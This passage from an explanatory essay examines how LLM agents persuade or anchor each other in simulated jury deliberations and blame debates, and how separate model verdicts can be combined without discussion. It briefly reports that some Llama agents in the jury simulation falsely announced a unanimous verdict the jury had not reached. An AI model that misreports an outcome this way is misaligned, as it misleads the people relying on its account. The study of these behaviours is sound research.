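In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), agents barely persuaded each other. Twelve agents played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror who doubts a murder charge gradually wins over the other eleven. Ersoz ran the deliberation nine times with GPT-4o and nine times with Llama 4 Scout, and 17 of the 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict.

| Condition | Vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Vote changes per run, Llama 4 Scout |
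|---|---|---|
| Eleven jurors start at guilty, one at not guilty | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No starting votes assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Starting votes assigned, jurors told to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The only verdict was an acquittal by Llama agents with no assigned votes. It took six vote changes, so at least six of the twelve jurors must have favoured acquittal at the first count, and even in this run one juror did not persuade the other eleven.

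Ersoz blames the deadlock on anchoring, or agents sticking to their initial position. He attributes the gap between the models to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback. Comparing two models cannot establish this second explanation, because they differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training. Each condition also had only three runs.

The characters may be a simpler explanation for much of the deadlock. Each prompt described a juror's temperament and favourite arguments, and one character was "absolutely certain the boy is guilty". Removing the assigned votes left those descriptions in place, so an agent that refused to change its vote may have been following its description. The doubter also held out against eleven opponents, which is hard to explain if agents simply follow majorities. Some Llama agents announced a unanimous verdict that the jury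 had not reached and wrote "THE END", as if they were finishing a script.

### Why some agents yield and others do not

GPT-4o took part in three of these experiments and behaved differently in each. It often adopted other copies' answers to exam questions, lost confidence in a moral rating only when every peer opposed it, and almost never changed its vote as a juror. Much of the difference must therefore come from how the experiments were designed.

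In the blame debates, an agent's own previous answers matter most. GPT-4.1 followed a verdict it saw before answering but resisted the same kind of verdict afterwards. In another experiment, Wang and Koch tested the effect of past answers by giving a model a rating it had not favoured. The content was identical each time, but the prompt attributed it to different sources. GPT-4o moved towards the rating in 91% of trials when the prompt falsely called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI.

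That effect was much weaker in most newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted a supposed previous answer in only 12% of trials. If inertia comes from a model seeing its own earlier verdict in the prompt, the gap between answering together and answering in turn could be smaller for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4.1, but nobody has run the blame debates with GPT-5.4.

Distance also affects whether a model changes its rating. Wang and Koch found that models moved readily towards a rating one or two steps from their own and much less towards one four or more steps away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position that far from its own in 157 trials. Two agents on a seven-point scale can therefore reach agreement through small concessions, as the agents did in the discussion about the two children. A juror choosing between guilty and not guilty can't do this because there is no position in between.

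The standard for success also differs, because two models debating blame need only one of them to switch, while a jury of twelve fails if a single agent holds out. If each of eleven jurors independently had an 80% chance of being persuaded, all eleven would be persuaded only about 9% of the time. A hung jury is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot be persuaded, but GPT-4o's single vote change per run is stronger evidence that these characters were rarely persuaded.

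### Combining verdicts without a discussion

A system can avoid order effects by asking each model separately and combining the answers. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, did this for 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Each model scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the narrator's conduct was under five moral outlooks, including justice and deontology.

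A simple average would count every model equally. Yuan and colleagues instead assume that each case has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and estimate how each model tends to score the two kinds. If $a_m$ is the score from model $m$, the odds that the case is acceptable are

$$\frac{P(\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{unacceptable})} \times \prod_m \frac{f_m(a_m \mid \text{acceptable})}{f_m(a_m \mid \text{unacceptable})}$$

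The first fraction is the odds before any model has answered. Each later fraction compares how likely a model is to give its score in an acceptable case with how likely it is to give that score in an unacceptable one. The labels are unknown, so the method starts with guesses, uses them to estimate how each model tends to score each kind of case, improves the guesses using those estimates, and repeats until the numbers barely change.

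Under the published estimates, a score of 0.3 from GPT-4o-mini multiplies the odds against acceptability by about 30. The same score from Llama 2 13B, whose scores for the two kinds of case overlap more, multiplies them by only 2.5. This weighting makes the result resistant to noise. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, its extreme scores dominated the simple average but hardly affected the weighted result.

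The method handles errors that models share much less well. Multiplying the fractions assumes that, once the label is fixed, each model's score is independent of the others. If two copies of GPT-4o-mini both gave 0.3, the formula would count that as 900 to 1 against, although the second copy might add almost no information. "Reliability" is also circular, since a model gets more weight by scoring in line with a consensus it helps to create. A model with unusual but well-founded judgements would therefore lose influence.

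A debate also gives models unequal weight, but on a different basis. After the simultaneous debates with GPT-4.1, the agreed verdicts closely resembled GPT-4.1's first verdicts, because its partners did nearly all the switching. When GPT-4.1 answered second, Claude had more influence. Neither arrangement gave more weight to the model that judged better.

In a discussion, one model can offer an argument that the others had missed. Mixed groups gained accuracy this way on the factual tasks described earlier, but Hao and colleagues found no such gain among copies of the same model. Over 4,900 exam questions, the majority vote of GPT-4o agents was right 77.35% of the time whether they read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

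### Is agreement a good standard for a moral answer?

Hao and colleagues could check the vote against an answer key, but moral dilemmas don't have one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for "coherence over correctness", treating the consensus as a point of reference rather than the truth. They also say nobody has settled what would make one moral consensus better than another.

Even so, they describe some departures from the consensus as misunderstandings and adjust a model's internal representation of terms such as "deontology" to make the model agree more with the consensus. In one test, this raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with the consensus on deontology from 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. The improvement shows that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but a consistently biased consensus would have one too.

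It is reasonable to give agreement some weight when several models with different training judge a story separately, because their shared verdict is less likely to come from one model's odd reading. The verdict has further support if it stays the same when the wording changes. But the models could still share a bias. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both cleared the narrator in roughly 80% to 90% of their first verdicts, on posts chosen because people disagreed about them. At those rates, the two models would often agree even if neither had read the story closely.

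Agreement after a debate is even weaker evidence, because the later verdicts depend on the earlier ones. When the three models answered in turn, they all agreed in almost every debate, but the order could change which verdict they agreed on. A user who saw only the final verdict would not know that the commenters had been split, or that the models might have blamed someone else if a different model had gone first. If the user also saw each model's separate first verdict, they could at least tell whether all three had agreed from the start or two had followed the third.
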